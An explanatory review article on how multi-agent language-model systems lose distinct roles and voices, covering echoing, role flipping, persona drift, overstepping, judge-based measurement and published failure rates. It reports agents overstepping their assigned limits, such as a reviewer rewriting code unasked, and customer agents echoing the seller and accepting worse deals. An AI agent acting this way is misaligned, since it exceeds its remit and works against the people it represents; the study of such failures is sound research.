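# Keeping AI Agents' Roles and Voices Distinct: Design Techniques and the Evidence for Them

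## What agent roles and voices are, and how they get lost

A language-model agent is a large language model that runs in a loop, with its own instructions, message history and sometimes tools such as a search function or a booking system. Developers also let agents talk to one another. For example, a buyer's agent negotiates with a seller's agent, one agent writes code that another reviews, or a model plays a troubled client so that researchers can collect dialogues without recording real people. These arrangements depend on the agents staying different from each other, since a simulated client that starts giving advice is no longer useful as a client.

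Agents often become less distinct over long conversations. They swap jobs, copy each other's phrasing, or slip into the polite, helpful manner that most chat models share. Developers have tried many remedies, from adding one line to the instructions to retraining the model. A remedy may keep the agents' jobs distinct, keep their writing styles distinct, or improve their work, and it can succeed at one while failing at the others.

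### How two models hold a conversation

A language model on its own only continues text. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes making it a conversation partner by adding an opening prompt that sets the scene and a turn-taking program that alternates the model's text with text from outside. When two agents talk, the outside text comes from a second model with its own opening prompt. The opening prompt, now usually called the system prompt, contains the standing instructions at the start of a model's input. An agent's context is its whole input, from the system prompt to the latest message. A turn is one message by one agent, together with any tool use before it.

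Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, write the context out as a sequence. Call the agents A and B, their system prompts $s_A$ and $s_B$, and their messages $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ and $b_1, b_2, \ldots$. When B has to answer A's third message, for example, its input is

$$(s_B, a_1, b_1, a_2, b_2, a_3)$$

and the model's continuation becomes $b_3$. The program then builds A's next input the same way, with $s_A$ at the front and $b_3$ at the end. Li and colleagues ran two copies of one model against each other like this. Apart from who spoke first, the system prompt was all that made the copies different agents, and that text keeps its length while everything after it grows.

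In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) built commercial versions of this loop. In one, a customer agent books a room from a hotel agent. The customer agent's system prompt gives its identity, its requirements (a king bed and Wi-Fi at no more than $150 a night) and a private scoring rule that includes one point for every dollar saved. The hotel agent's prompt tells it to put revenue first and gives it a tenth of a point for each dollar of extra profit. The agents see each other's messages but not each other's tool results, scores or reasoning, and no human is present to notice if one of them loses track of which side it represents.

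The context also has to mark who wrote each message. The program attaches a label for this: "assistant" for the model's own earlier messages and "user" for incoming ones. Standing instructions carry a separate label whose name varies by model. In the tests of *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), the opening message went out as a "system" message to Qwen models and as a "developer" message to gpt-oss. A hotel booking of four messages then looks like this from the two sides:

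| Message | Label in the customer agent's context | Label in the hotel agent's context |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The customer agent requests a king room with Wi-Fi | assistant | user |
| 2. The hotel agent offers one at $160 | user | assistant |
| 3. The customer agent proposes $145 | assistant | user |
| 4. The hotel agent accepts and confirms the booking | user | assistant |

When a customer agent talks to a business agent, each message has opposite labels in the two agents' contexts. In the customer agent's context, its own messages are labeled "assistant" and the business's are labeled "user". This is the reverse of an ordinary chat product, where the customer is the "user" and the business's agent is the "assistant".

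Labels can also be wrong. If a developer keeps one transcript, labelled from the hotel agent's side, and feeds it to both agents, the hotel's offers look like the customer agent's own past messages when the customer agent reads it. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) proposes that this kind of mismatch leads a model to continue in its partner's role.

### Role and voice

An agent's role is defined by whose interests it represents, what it should produce and what it should leave to others. Its voice is its recognisable way of writing, including its vocabulary, tone, sentence structure and attitude towards whoever it is talking to. A persona, a described character such as "an anxious first-time investor", may define both.

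An agent can lose its role or its voice without losing the other. The customer agent in the table would lose only its voice if it kept pressing for $145 but picked up the hotel's exclamation marks and brochure phrases. A code reviewer told to write in short, dry sentences would lose only its role if it stopped commenting and did the programmer's job of rewriting the code, but still explained the changes in short, dry sentences.

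Something similar to the customer's case has happened in experiments. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, paired different models in 20-turn debates, with one assigned to support a controversial proposal and the other to oppose it. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners did this more when debating Claude Haiku than when debating copies of themselves. Positions on the topic did not spread as consistently. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to soften towards neutral whichever side they were assigned, and GPT models assigned to oppose sometimes ended up more supportive. Grok 4.1 reported a strongly supportive stance throughout, but it also leaned towards support in discussions where it had no assigned side, which weakens the evidence that it was keeping to its role.

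Whether losing the role or the voice matters depends on the task. A purchasing agent that writes like a concierge may do no harm if it still gets the price. In synthetic dialogues, however, the manner of speaking is a large part of what the researchers wanted.

### Four kinds of failure

Role flipping is when two agents swap functions. *CAMEL* (2023), an early framework in which a "user" agent gives instructions and an "assistant" agent carries them out, reports cases where the assistant suddenly started giving instructions and the user followed them. The CAMEL prompts therefore include the line "Never flip roles!" *Under the Surface* (2024) found flips in simulated conversations between agents with assigned occupations. Flips were rare in the first six messages, and were up to ten times as common in some occupations as in others.

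Echoing happens when an agent drops its own role and speaks or decides as its partner would, even if the partner stays in role. In one of the dialogues from Shekkizhar and colleagues, a customer agent running on Gemini-2.5-Pro had secured a room at $140, and the hotel agent had confirmed the booking. The customer agent then sent the confirmation back to the hotel, addressed the hotel by the customer's own surname, and added, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!" The deal was already done, so the slip did not affect the price. In another dialogue, the slip came before the deal was done. When the hotel offered $160, a customer agent on Gemini-2.5-Flash read the offer back as though the hotel were the guest and asked whether it could assist with anything else. The booking went through at $160 with no further haggling. Both conversations count as successful if the only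 test is whether someone booked a room.

Persona drift is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned persona as a conversation grows longer. The agent need not take on its partner's role. Li and colleagues use the broader term "instruction drift" because their test instructions range from characters to answer formats. One instruction is "Always reply in French." An agent that drifts from it would start in French and slip into English some rounds later.

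Role overstepping is doing work that belongs to another agent. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Own Role*, say an agent oversteps if it does anything that another role's instructions list as that role's responsibility. Their example is a code reviewer who edits the code directly. The reviewer may also have reviewed the code, so the two agents haven't swapped roles, but the programmer now has a file that changed without warning. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity*, found that most overstepping in ChatDev, a simulated software company made up of agents, happened in the early talks about requirements between the chief executive and the chief product officer.

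A single conversation can fall under several of these categories. Luo and Laban quote a dialogue in which a client agent begins as a person overwhelmed by financial planning. In its second message, the client asks the other agent whether it has thought about creating a budget. Later the client offers encouragement and promises to be there if needed, and the agent that was supposed to be listening thanks it. The client has drifted from its persona and is echoing its partner, and by the end the two have more or less flipped roles.

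### Three proposed causes

Three explanations recur in this literature. All are hypotheses, but they make different predictions, and some existing observations already count against each one.

One possible cause is that the system prompt loses influence as the history grows. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, computes each new token (a word or part of a word) by distributing a fixed total of attention over all the earlier tokens, so a longer history can leave less attention for the opening instructions. If this is the cause, any instruction should fade, regardless of the role it describes or the conversation partner, and restating the role should bring it back.

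Li and colleagues found that instructions faded within eight rounds (sixteen messages) in 2023 models. They reran the test with the partner's system prompt left empty and concluded that the partner's instructions did not cause the drift. They also measured falling attention to the system prompt in a smaller model, but claim only that attention and instruction-following decline together. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, which is consistent with instructions fading over a conversation. But GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, the models that echoed least, did so at around turns 3 and 4 when they echoed at all, and a long history can hardly be the cause there.

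Some of the evidence from conversation length is also weaker than it seems. *Under the Surface* reports that conversations with a role flip averaged 20.1 messages, against 14.4 for the whole data set. Longer conversations have more messages in which a flip can happen, so such a gap would appear even if the risk per message never changed.

Another explanation is that models lose their roles because of how they are trained. After a model has learned to continue text, developers train it further to cooperate, explain and make suggestions, and in nearly all of that material the model serves the human. Luo and Laban suggest that this training draws a model playing a client back towards the assistant's role. If so, customers should turn into sellers much more often than sellers into customers, and a model's susceptibility should depend more on how it was trained than on its size.

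Shekkizhar and colleagues found both patterns. Customer agents accounted for most of the echoing in all three of their commercial settings. Echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70% across all models, and two small Llama models echoed less than many larger ones. In its reasoning text, one Gemini customer agent treated the requirements in its own system prompt as the wishes of a "user" and planned to report back to that user, as an assistant usually would. However, such reasoning text may be a rationalisation of a decision already made.

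The comparison between customers and sellers was uneven. The experiment had 22 customer configurations but only three seller configurations, which the researchers had picked for being steady. Echoing was also much rarer in medical consultations, even though a patient, like a hotel guest, is not an assistant. Shekkizhar and colleagues guess that the doctor's clear authority keeps both agents in their roles. If so, training does not fully explain echoing.

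The remaining explanation is feedback. Each agent's output becomes the other's input, and language models readily continue patterns in their context. If a client slips into giving advice and the partner responds to it as advice, the history then contains two messages in which the client is the adviser. If this explanation is right, failures should depend on the partner and come in runs, and a partner who objected to the first slip could stop them. The budget dialogue followed this pattern, as did a car sale in the *Echoing* experiments, where the customer agent offered to "include the backup camera" at a price it named itself and the sales agent went to prepare the paperwork.

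In Ko and Geiping's debates, the same model picked up different habits from different opponents, which supports the view that the effect depends on the partner. They also cite Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, in which more than 90% of conversations between copies of the model moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. One possible explanation they mention is that each copy returns the other's warmth slightly more strongly. But when copies of one model discussed a topic without assigned sides, their opinions settled at a level typical of the model instead of growing steadily more extreme.

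Agents should lose their roles and voices more as a conversation gets longer, whether the cause is a fading prompt or a feedback loop, so observing that increase doesn't show which is responsible. The causes could also combine. An agent's instructions might lose influence, its default style from training might take over, and its partner's replies might then reinforce that style.

### Where the remedies act

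The easiest way to keep agents in role is to change their instructions. Developers write firmer role descriptions and explicit prohibitions into the system prompt, or give the agents contrasting personas. They can also reinforce the role during the conversation, either with a role reminder, which is a short message telling the agent to keep to its part, or by re-injection, which inserts the full role text again. Reminders and re-injection should help if agents lose their roles because the prompt's influence fades as the conversation goes on.

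Other techniques change the history each agent sees. A program can relabel the shared transcript from each agent's point of view. It can also use context isolation, giving each agent only its own working history, and pass work along in a handoff, often with a summary instead of the full record. Less of one agent's text then reaches the other, which should weaken any feedback.

Designers can also control the format of messages. A message schema is a fixed set of fields that every message must fill, such as the sender's role and the text. A standard operating procedure goes further by specifying which agent produces which document for whom. Turn order is usually controlled by an orchestrator, an agent or program that assigns work, picks the next speaker and decides when to stop. The simplest control over turns is a limit on their number.

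The last group of techniques concerns the model itself. Developers can build a mixed-model team, whose members run on different models and so start out with different habits. They can also train a model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute its output. Zhou and colleagues do this because they consider limits written into a prompt "soft" and prone to degrade over many rounds. Yang and colleagues leave the weights unchanged and, while the agent is writing, adjust the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes to produce each token.

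## How role adherence and distinct voices are measured

To compare remedies, researchers must be able to tell when an agent has lost its role or voice. Most of this measurement is automated because reading every conversation by hand is rarely practical. Shekkizhar and colleagues, for example, had more than 2,500 conversations. The measures use different evidence and can produce different results for the same agent.

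### Using a language model as the judge

Shekkizhar and colleagues detect echoing with an LLM judge, a language model that labels other models' messages. GPT-4o reads a finished conversation $H$ together with the identities of the two agents, $I_i$ and $I_j$, and returns three items:

$$\text{EchoEvalLM}(H, I_i, I_j) = \{\sigma, a_e, m_e\}$$

Here $\sigma$ is 1 if an agent left its role and 0 if neither did, $a_e$ is the agent that left it, and $m_e$ is the first message that doesn't fit the role. Looking up $m_e$ in the conversation gives the turn in which it appears. The echoing rate is the share of conversations in which $\sigma$ is 1.

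Each setting has its own judge prompt. The hotel version lists both sides' duties and gives phrases that would be wrong coming from a customer, such as "Our hotel offers". A judge with these instructions should catch a customer agent that welcomes guests, but it could easily miss one that stops bargaining and still sounds like a customer, because most of the listed signs concern wording. The yes-or-no label is also the same for one misplaced sentence as for a complete swap of roles, and it doesn't show whether the agent recovered. Because the judge evaluated only the conversations that ended in a deal (about 93%), the rates leave out any echoing that prevented one.

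To validate the judge, AI researchers labelled 150 conversations without seeing its verdicts. The sample was meant to be half flagged and half unflagged. Their labels matched the judge's in 91.1% of the conversations. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.82. The researchers confirmed 87% of the judge's flags (precision), and the judge flagged 95% of the conversations they labelled as echoing (recall).

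These percentages can't come from 150 conversations, but they fit a sample of 90 exactly. If the sample was 90, the reviewers confirmed echoing in 39 of the 45 flagged conversations and found it in two of the 45 unflagged ones.

The 95% recall figure is also inflated because flagged conversations were so common in the sample. If the judge flagged 50 of a model's 1,000 conversations, and erred on flagged and unflagged conversations at the same rates as in the sample, about 43 of the flags would be right, but it would have missed about 42 other cases. That estimate rests on only two missed conversations, but low echoing rates are clearly less certain than the recall figure suggests. The reviewers also worked from the judge's own prompt, so their agreement shows that the judge applies the prompt much as people do, not that the prompt describes echoing well.

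The researchers then gave three other models the same task, on 100 conversations from each setting:

| Judge | Conversations flagged | Agreement with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | – |
| GPT-120B | 38.3% | 88.9% |
| Claude Haiku | 40.9% | 82.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.2% | 79.6% |

Changing the judge can raise an echoing rate by more than half, so rates from studies with different judges aren't directly comparable. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that their reported rates may be too low, since GPT-4o flagged the fewest conversations. But if, as in their human check, people find echoing in only about 4% of the conversations that GPT-4o passes, most of the extra ones flagged by GPT-4.1 are probably false alarms.

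### When judges and people disagree

Luo and Laban used a version of this test that returns only the yes-or-no label, with Qwen-max as the judge. They compared ordinary shared histories with histories relabelled from each agent's point of view. In the relabelled condition, the judge flagged echoing in 3% to 24% of conversations, depending on which models were paired. Human annotators found no echoing in any pairing.

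With ordinary histories, the judge mostly erred in the opposite direction, finding less echoing than people did in eight of the nine pairings. When DeepSeek-V3.2 played the client and GPT-4o-mini the listener, the judge's rate rose from 4% with ordinary histories to 7% with relabelled ones, while the human rate fell from 12% to zero. Someone relying on the judge would have concluded that relabelling slightly increased echoing in this pairing.

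This judge had also done well in validation. On a sample of conversations with ordinary histories, its precision was 97%, its recall 86% and its overall agreement with people 86%. Those three figures are compatible only if roughly 86% of the sample contained echoing, although the rates people found for ordinary histories average about 38% across the pairings. When nearly every conversation contains echoing, few can produce false alarms. The high precision is therefore weak evidence of how the judge will perform once a remedy has made echoing rare, which is when researchers most need it to be accurate.

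The human labels are also uncertain. Two annotators independently labelled 200 conversations and agreed on 92%, with a kappa of 0.72. According to the paper's main text, annotators read every relabelled conversation, but according to a table caption, they checked only those the judge had flagged. If the caption is right, the zeros could leave out cases that the judge missed.

### Asking the agent about itself

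Judges that detect echoing check an agent's messages for signs of its partner's role. Persona drift needs a different test because a drifting agent may not resemble its partner. Luo and Laban measure drift with three probe questions about the values that guide the client's decisions, how the client copes with stress, and what motivates the client at this stage of life.

They ask the client agent these questions before the conversation starts and keep the answers as a baseline. During the conversation, they ask again in a separate call to the same model, with the same persona and the conversation history so far. The answers never enter the real conversation, so the probing doesn't remind the agent of its persona.

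An embedding model then turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. If $E(A^{(0)})$ is the vector for a baseline answer and $E(A^{(t)})$ the vector for the answer at turn $t$, drift is

$$\text{Drift}^{(t)} = 1 - \cos\left(E(A^{(0)}), E(A^{(t)})\right)$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and drift is 1 minus the cosine, so a cosine of 0.85 gives a drift of 0.15. The area under the curve of drift over a conversation gives that conversation's total drift.

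The baseline is the agent's own first answer, not the persona text, so an agent that misread its persona from the start and never changed would show no drift. The formula would also count some reasonable changes as drift. For example, a client who has talked through a money problem might reasonably give a different answer afterwards to the question about what guides the client's decisions "in this situation". The formula also gives a distance without a direction, so it can't distinguish a client turning into an adviser from one turning into a different client.

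Agents may also describe themselves correctly while behaving otherwise, and probe questions would miss this kind of drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues in which models kept giving answers that fitted their persona when asked directly, while their unprompted behaviour in conversation moved away from it.

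### Scoring behaviour with a questionnaire

Leins and colleagues rate how the agent behaves during the conversation. Their agents play a student with high or moderate ADHD symptoms who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation has 28 messages. After every four messages, four LLM judges fill in an 18-item symptom scale from the Conners' Adult ADHD Rating Scales, a questionnaire designed for people who observe a patient. The judges see only the latest four messages, not the instructions given to the agent playing the student.

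Each item gets a score from 0 to 3. The researchers average the judges' scores for each item, then add the 18 averages for a total between 0 and 54. Each conversation produces seven totals, and a change from the first total indicates drift.

The judges were highly consistent. The intraclass correlation, which approaches 1 when judges rank the same passages high and low, was 0.899 for a single judge and 0.973 for the average of four. In its usual form this statistic ignores constant differences in severity, so it would stay the same if one judge added three points to every score. The researchers collected no human ratings, and the four models that acted as judges also played the students, so some of the agreement could come from shared blind spots.

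Like the probe baseline, the first total comes from the agent's own behaviour, so a student who begins as a caricature and remains one counts as stable. A low score may also mean only that the student had no occasion to mention being distracted in the last four messages. The method also requires a suitable questionnaire. Clinical scales exist for ADHD, but there is no standard 18-item scale for a hotel guest or a code reviewer.

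### Comparing behaviour with every role description

The measures so far compare an agent with its own starting point or look for signs of its partner's role. For teams, Zhou and colleagues use a role clarity matrix to show whose job each agent's work most resembles.

They embed each agent's role description and everything the agent wrote. For agents $i$ and $j$, $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between agent $i$'s behaviour and agent $j$'s role description. Suppose a programmer's messages have a similarity of 0.8 to the programmer's description and 0.5 to the reviewer's. The reviewer's messages have a similarity of 0.6 to the programmer's description and 0.7 to the reviewer's own:

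$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.5 \\ 0.6 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

A softmax then turns each row into shares that add up to 1. It divides each similarity by a temperature $\tau$, raises $e$ to the result, and divides by the row's total. With $\tau = 0.1$, the programmer's share for its own role is $e^{8}/(e^{8}+e^{5}) \approx 0.95$, and the reviewer's is $e^{7}/(e^{6}+e^{7}) \approx 0.73$. If each agent matched only its own description, the result would be the identity matrix $I$, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Subtracting $I$ leaves the departures from perfect separation:

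$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.95 & 0.05 \\ 0.27 & 0.73 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.05 & 0.05 \\ 0.27 & -0.27 \end{pmatrix}$$

The Frobenius norm condenses this matrix into one number, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Here it is about 0.39. The role clarity score is

$$C = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert M \rVert_F} \approx \frac{1}{1.39} \approx 0.72$$

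Most of the lost clarity comes from the reviewer, whose messages are nearly as close to the programmer's description as to its own.

Two agents whose behaviour fits both descriptions equally well score 0.5 rather than 0, and two that have completely swapped roles score about 0.33. Five agents would also score 0.33 if all the similarities were equal, so scores from teams of different sizes aren't comparable. The score also depends on the temperature: at $\tau = 1$, the similarities in the example give 0.53 instead of 0.72, although the agents have written the same text.

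Zhou and colleagues also report an overstepping rate, the share of test cases in which an agent crosses its role boundary at least once in ten turns. This rate also depends on the definitions used. For untrained Qwen agents, it was 46.4% under a strict rule about the format of the agents' decisions and 67.0% under a looser one.

Overstepping rates and role clarity scores often don't change together. Untrained Qwen agents overstepped in 46% of cases on one set of software tasks and 81% on another, but their role clarity scores were nearly the same, at 0.533 and 0.528. Training on examples of good role behaviour cut overstepping to 10.6% for Qwen and to zero for Llama, but the scores stayed at 0.52 and 0.53. The scores rose well above that only when the training also rewarded role clarity directly.

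One possible reason is that the score averages over everything an agent wrote, so a single overstep in a long exchange hardly changes it. Another is that the model being trained also computes the embeddings of its own behaviour, so it could learn to place them closer to the right description without changing what it writes. A rise in the score is therefore weak evidence of better behaviour unless the overstepping rate also falls.

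To assess whether the team's work improved, which neither measure above shows, Zhou and colleagues average three scores for the finished software: how much of the code is free of placeholders, how often it compiles, and how closely its embedding matches that of the written requirements.

### Measuring voice

Voice has received much less attention than role. The nearest thing in these experiments is persona retrieval, which tests whether a client's messages reveal which persona produced them. Luo and Laban generated ten conversations for each persona. They joined all the client's messages from a conversation into one text, embedded it, and looked for the $K$ most similar texts from other conversations. Retrieval succeeds if at least one of these neighbours has the same persona. For $n$ conversations,

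$$\text{Acc@}K = \frac{\text{conversations with a same-persona neighbour among the nearest } K}{n}$$

With $K = 1$, accuracy ranged from 50% to 99% across the model pairings, compared with 2% when the researchers shuffled the persona labels. That 2% fits a pool of about 50 personas rather than the 500 in each data set, where a random neighbour would match only about 0.2% of the time. A smaller pool makes retrieval easier.

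High accuracy here doesn't show that the personas have distinct voices. The prompt that produced the persona descriptions told the model to focus on background and current concern, "not speaking style or linguistic behavior". One client worries about a pension and another about a divorce, so ten conversations with the first client will resemble each other in topic whether that client is curt or gushing.

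The embeddings make this worse. Luo and Laban justify their drift measure by assuming that embeddings barely change when someone rewords a sentence. That is useful for measuring drift in beliefs or motives, but it is a serious defect for measuring voice, because a measure of voice has to distinguish two wordings of the same thought. If the assumption holds, a curt pension client and a gushing one with the same problem should have similar embeddings, while two equally curt clients with different problems should have very different ones.

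Retrieval also compares clients only with other clients. If a client and its listener began writing in exactly the same way, the topic would still identify the client's persona, and accuracy could stay near 100%.

Researchers who study writing style avoid much of this by counting features that depend less on the subject, such as function words ("the", "but", "of"). Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured both function words and open-class features (nouns, verbs and the like) in real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages. The model moved towards its users' style far more than people normally do with each other, while the users adapted to the model about as much as they would to another person. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) also studies this convergence and cites a finding by Kandra, Demberg and Koller that models adapt their syntax to a conversational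 partner.

The users in Blevins's data were people, so the result doesn't show how quickly two agents' voices merge, but the same approach would work for agents. A simple version compares how often agent B uses a word right after agent A uses it with how often B uses it overall. If B writes "but" in 20% of its messages, and in 35% of those that follow a "but" from A, B's convergence on that word is 15 percentage points. Repeating the calculation with the agents swapped shows which one is copying the other.

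Even this would miss agents that both slide into the standard assistant manner without copying each other, which is one of the most common ways to lose a voice. It would also miss agents that sounded alike from the first message, because they have little room to converge. A more direct test would remove the names from messages on a single topic and train a classifier to identify which agent wrote each one. If two agents write equally often, guessing is right half the time, so accuracy that fell towards 50% late in a conversation would mean that their voices had merged.

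## How often agents break role in recorded multi-agent work

Published estimates of how often agents break role range from 1.5% to more than 80%. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted and which models they ran.

### The MAST failure labels

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest set of labelled logs. The set contains more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks, including ChatDev and AG2, a general toolkit for building agent teams. Each trace is the full record of one run by a team of agents.

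Expert annotators read 150 traces without a preset list of failures, noted what went wrong and grouped their notes into types. They then labelled batches of traces independently and revised the definitions where they disagreed. The resulting Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) has 14 failure modes in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result.

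By the end, the annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.88. To label traces at scale, the researchers gave OpenAI's o1 model the definitions and some examples. Its kappa against the human labels was 0.77, and 0.79 on systems not used to build the taxonomy. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)*, a public copy of 1,242 traces, shows whether o1 marked each of the 14 modes as present in each run, so a run can have several labels.

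The relevant failure mode in MAST is "disobey role specification", which applies when an agent fails to keep to the responsibilities and limits of its role. This may lead it to behave like another agent. In ChatDev, for example, the chief product officer sometimes takes over the chief executive's job and settles the product vision alone. The definition is broad enough to cover both role overstepping and role flipping. None of the 14 modes concerns writing style, so MAST can't show how often agents lose their distinct voices.

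In the latest version, disobeying the role specification accounts for 1.5% of failures, the second-lowest share of the 14 failure types. Repeating steps accounts for 15.7%, and acting against one's own stated reasoning for 13.2%. The 14 shares total 100%, so the 1.5% is a share of all failure labels, not of runs.

The kappa values cover all 14 modes together, so they are weak evidence of how consistently annotators applied a label this rare. Annotators could disagree about role-breaking quite often without lowering the overall agreement much. Some role failures were probably also given other labels. A tester that never runs the tests has neglected its role, but an annotator could just as reasonably choose "no or incomplete verification".

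### Trials of better prompts and new team structures

Cemri and colleagues also tried to improve two of the systems. In ChatDev, the chief product officer sometimes ended discussions with the chief executive too early. They rewrote the role prompts so that only the senior agent could close a discussion, and told the code-checking agent to look for edge cases. In a separate trial, they changed the team's structure so that the work repeated in a loop until the chief technology officer approved it or it reached a maximum number of rounds.

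In AG2, a student agent and an assistant agent solved maths problems together. One change gave the prompt a clearer layout and a new section on checking the answer. Another replaced the pair with a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, and let only the verifier end the conversation.

| Version | ChatDev, 32 programming tasks | ChatDev, HumanEval | AG2 with GPT-4 | AG2 with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
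| Original | 25.0% | 89.6% | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| Improved prompts | 34.4% | 90.3% | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| New structure | 40.6% | 91.5% | 85.50% | 88.83% |

The largest gains came on the smallest test, a set of 32 programming tasks, where ChatDev went from 8 successes to 11 with the new prompts and 13 with the new structure. Differences of three or five tasks could easily be chance. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short programming problems, ChatDev solved about one more problem with the new prompts and three more with the new structure. AG2's prompt helped by about five percentage points with both models, but its new structure made a clear difference only with GPT-4o.

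These trials are weak evidence that clearer roles improve results, because the changes did more than clarify roles. Prompting an agent to check its answer could raise the success rate even if every agent already kept to its role. Cemri and colleagues conclude that such fixes aren't enough.

### Role flips in CAMEL conversations

CAMEL's message format makes role flips easy to count automatically, because the user agent should write "Instruction:" and the assistant agent should write "Solution:". *Under the Surface* counts a flip when either agent writes only the other's label. A message with both labels doesn't count as a flip, and a message with neither is an "interruption", which is often an apology or empty praise.

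By this measure, 2.94% of the conversations contained a flip. Interruptions occurred in 26.12% of conversations, and 8.22% of those also had a flip. This implies that only about 1.1% of conversations without an interruption had a flip. When a conversation had both, the interruption came first in 88.8% of cases.

In one example of agents breaking role, a user agent playing an accountant tells an assistant playing an actor to enter some expenses into the accounting software. The accountant then apologises for an error and asks the actor to repeat the last instruction. When the actor repeats it, the accountant treats this as an order and replies, "Solution: I will enter all the expenses". The actor answers, "Next request, please."

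The order of events fits the idea that a break in the pattern leads to a flip, but both are also more likely in longer conversations.

The check would also miss an assistant that gives orders without writing "Instruction:". It found role flips only by the user agent, although CAMEL's developers had described assistants that started giving instructions. These conversations come from 2023 models, so the 2.94% figure is mainly of historical interest.

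### Overstepping in ChatDev

Zhou and colleagues found much higher rates when they ran ChatDev with small models on 500 software tasks. Before any fine-tuning, agents overstepped their roles in 46.4% of cases with Qwen2.5-7B and 43.4% with Llama-3.1-8B. Task difficulty had no consistent effect. Qwen's rate rose from 43.0% on easy tasks to 49.7% on hard ones, while Llama's fell from 45.2% to 41.6%. The task set mattered more. On a different collection of software requests, the rates were 81% for Qwen and 62% for Llama.

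High rates are easy to reach because one overstep in ten turns is enough for a case to count. If every turn carried an independent 6% risk of overstepping, the share of cases with at least one overstep would be

$$1 - 0.94^{10} \approx 0.46$$

An agent could therefore keep to its role in 94% of its turns and still produce a rate like Qwen's.

It is also unclear how much of this is really overstepping. Detection relies on a marker that agents write when they reach a decision. When selecting conversations for training, Zhou and colleagues treated a correctly written marker as a sign that nobody had overstepped. If they used the same rule to calculate the rates, also accepting badly formatted markers should lower them. Instead, Qwen's rate rises to 67.0%, while Llama's barely changes, at 44.6%. At least for Qwen, the rate seems to depend heavily on formatting.

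### Why the rates disagree

The MAST figure looks so low partly because it is a share of labels rather than runs. Multiplying 1.5% by the average number of labels per run gives an estimate of the share of runs with a role failure. In a 2026 study described in Hugging Face's *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, researchers applied MAST to 310 traces of an agent that investigates faults in computer systems. Cemri, Pan and Stoica report an average of 2.6 failure modes per trace with Gemini-3-Flash and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B. At these averages, 1.5% of labels would correspond to roughly 4% to 8% of runs.

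That estimate is still far below 46%. Even if every run had all 14 labels, it would reach only 21%, so the unit of counting can't explain the whole gap. The 2026 study also doesn't settle how often newer models break role in teams, because its traces record an agent working with tools, not with teammates.

*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) shows the same effect for a whole group of failures. It counts the share of conversations with each type of label, and before training, 67.8% had a coordination failure between agents. In MAST's own data, misalignment between agents accounts for only 32.3% of labels. Besides counting in a different unit, the 2026 paper used small models and replaced o1 with GPT-5-mini as the judge.

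Researchers also differ in which runs they examine. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applies MAST only to failed runs and gives each one a primary label, plus any others that apply. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also excludes successful runs, whereas Cemri and colleagues label both successful and failed runs.

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. A team completes 100 runs, and 40 fail. An agent breaks role in six of the failed runs and two of the successful ones. Each failed run has three labels, and the annotator considers role-breaking the main cause of one failure.

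| What the researcher reports | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all runs | 8 of 100 | 8% |
| Share of failed runs | 6 of 40 | 15% |
| Share of labels on failed runs | 6 of 120 | 5% |
| Share of failed runs where it is the main cause | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

All four rates come from the same logs. Counting only failed runs raises the rate if agents break role more often in those runs. Allowing only one label per run lowers it if agents often break role in runs that also contain a more obvious error.

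The choice of judge also affects the results, as it does for echoing. Judge models in *MAESTRO* (2026) identified different faults in the same outputs.

Some published figures are also older or less independent than they seem. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a 36.94% share for misalignment between agents, a figure from an earlier version of MAST with far fewer traces. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports 1.5% for role-breaking as a result from its own traces. Its shares for the other failure modes also match those of Cemri and colleagues almost exactly, so the 1.5% shouldn't count as a second measurement.

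The choice of model probably explains most of the remaining gap. Cemri and colleagues also counted failures per 100 ChatDev runs, much as Zhou and colleagues do. They counted 45 failures to obey the role specification with CodeLlama-7B and 4 with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. When the system, unit and rough model size are the same, the two studies give similar results, with 45% in Cemri and colleagues' study and 46.4% and 43.4% in Zhou and colleagues'. The results may be close partly by luck, because the tasks and detection methods differ.

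The drop from 45 to 4 suggests that many role failures in ChatDev come from weak models. Size may not fully explain the drop, because CodeLlama is also older and from a different model family. The pattern also does not hold for echoing, where two small Llama models did better than many larger ones in the commercial conversations that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied.

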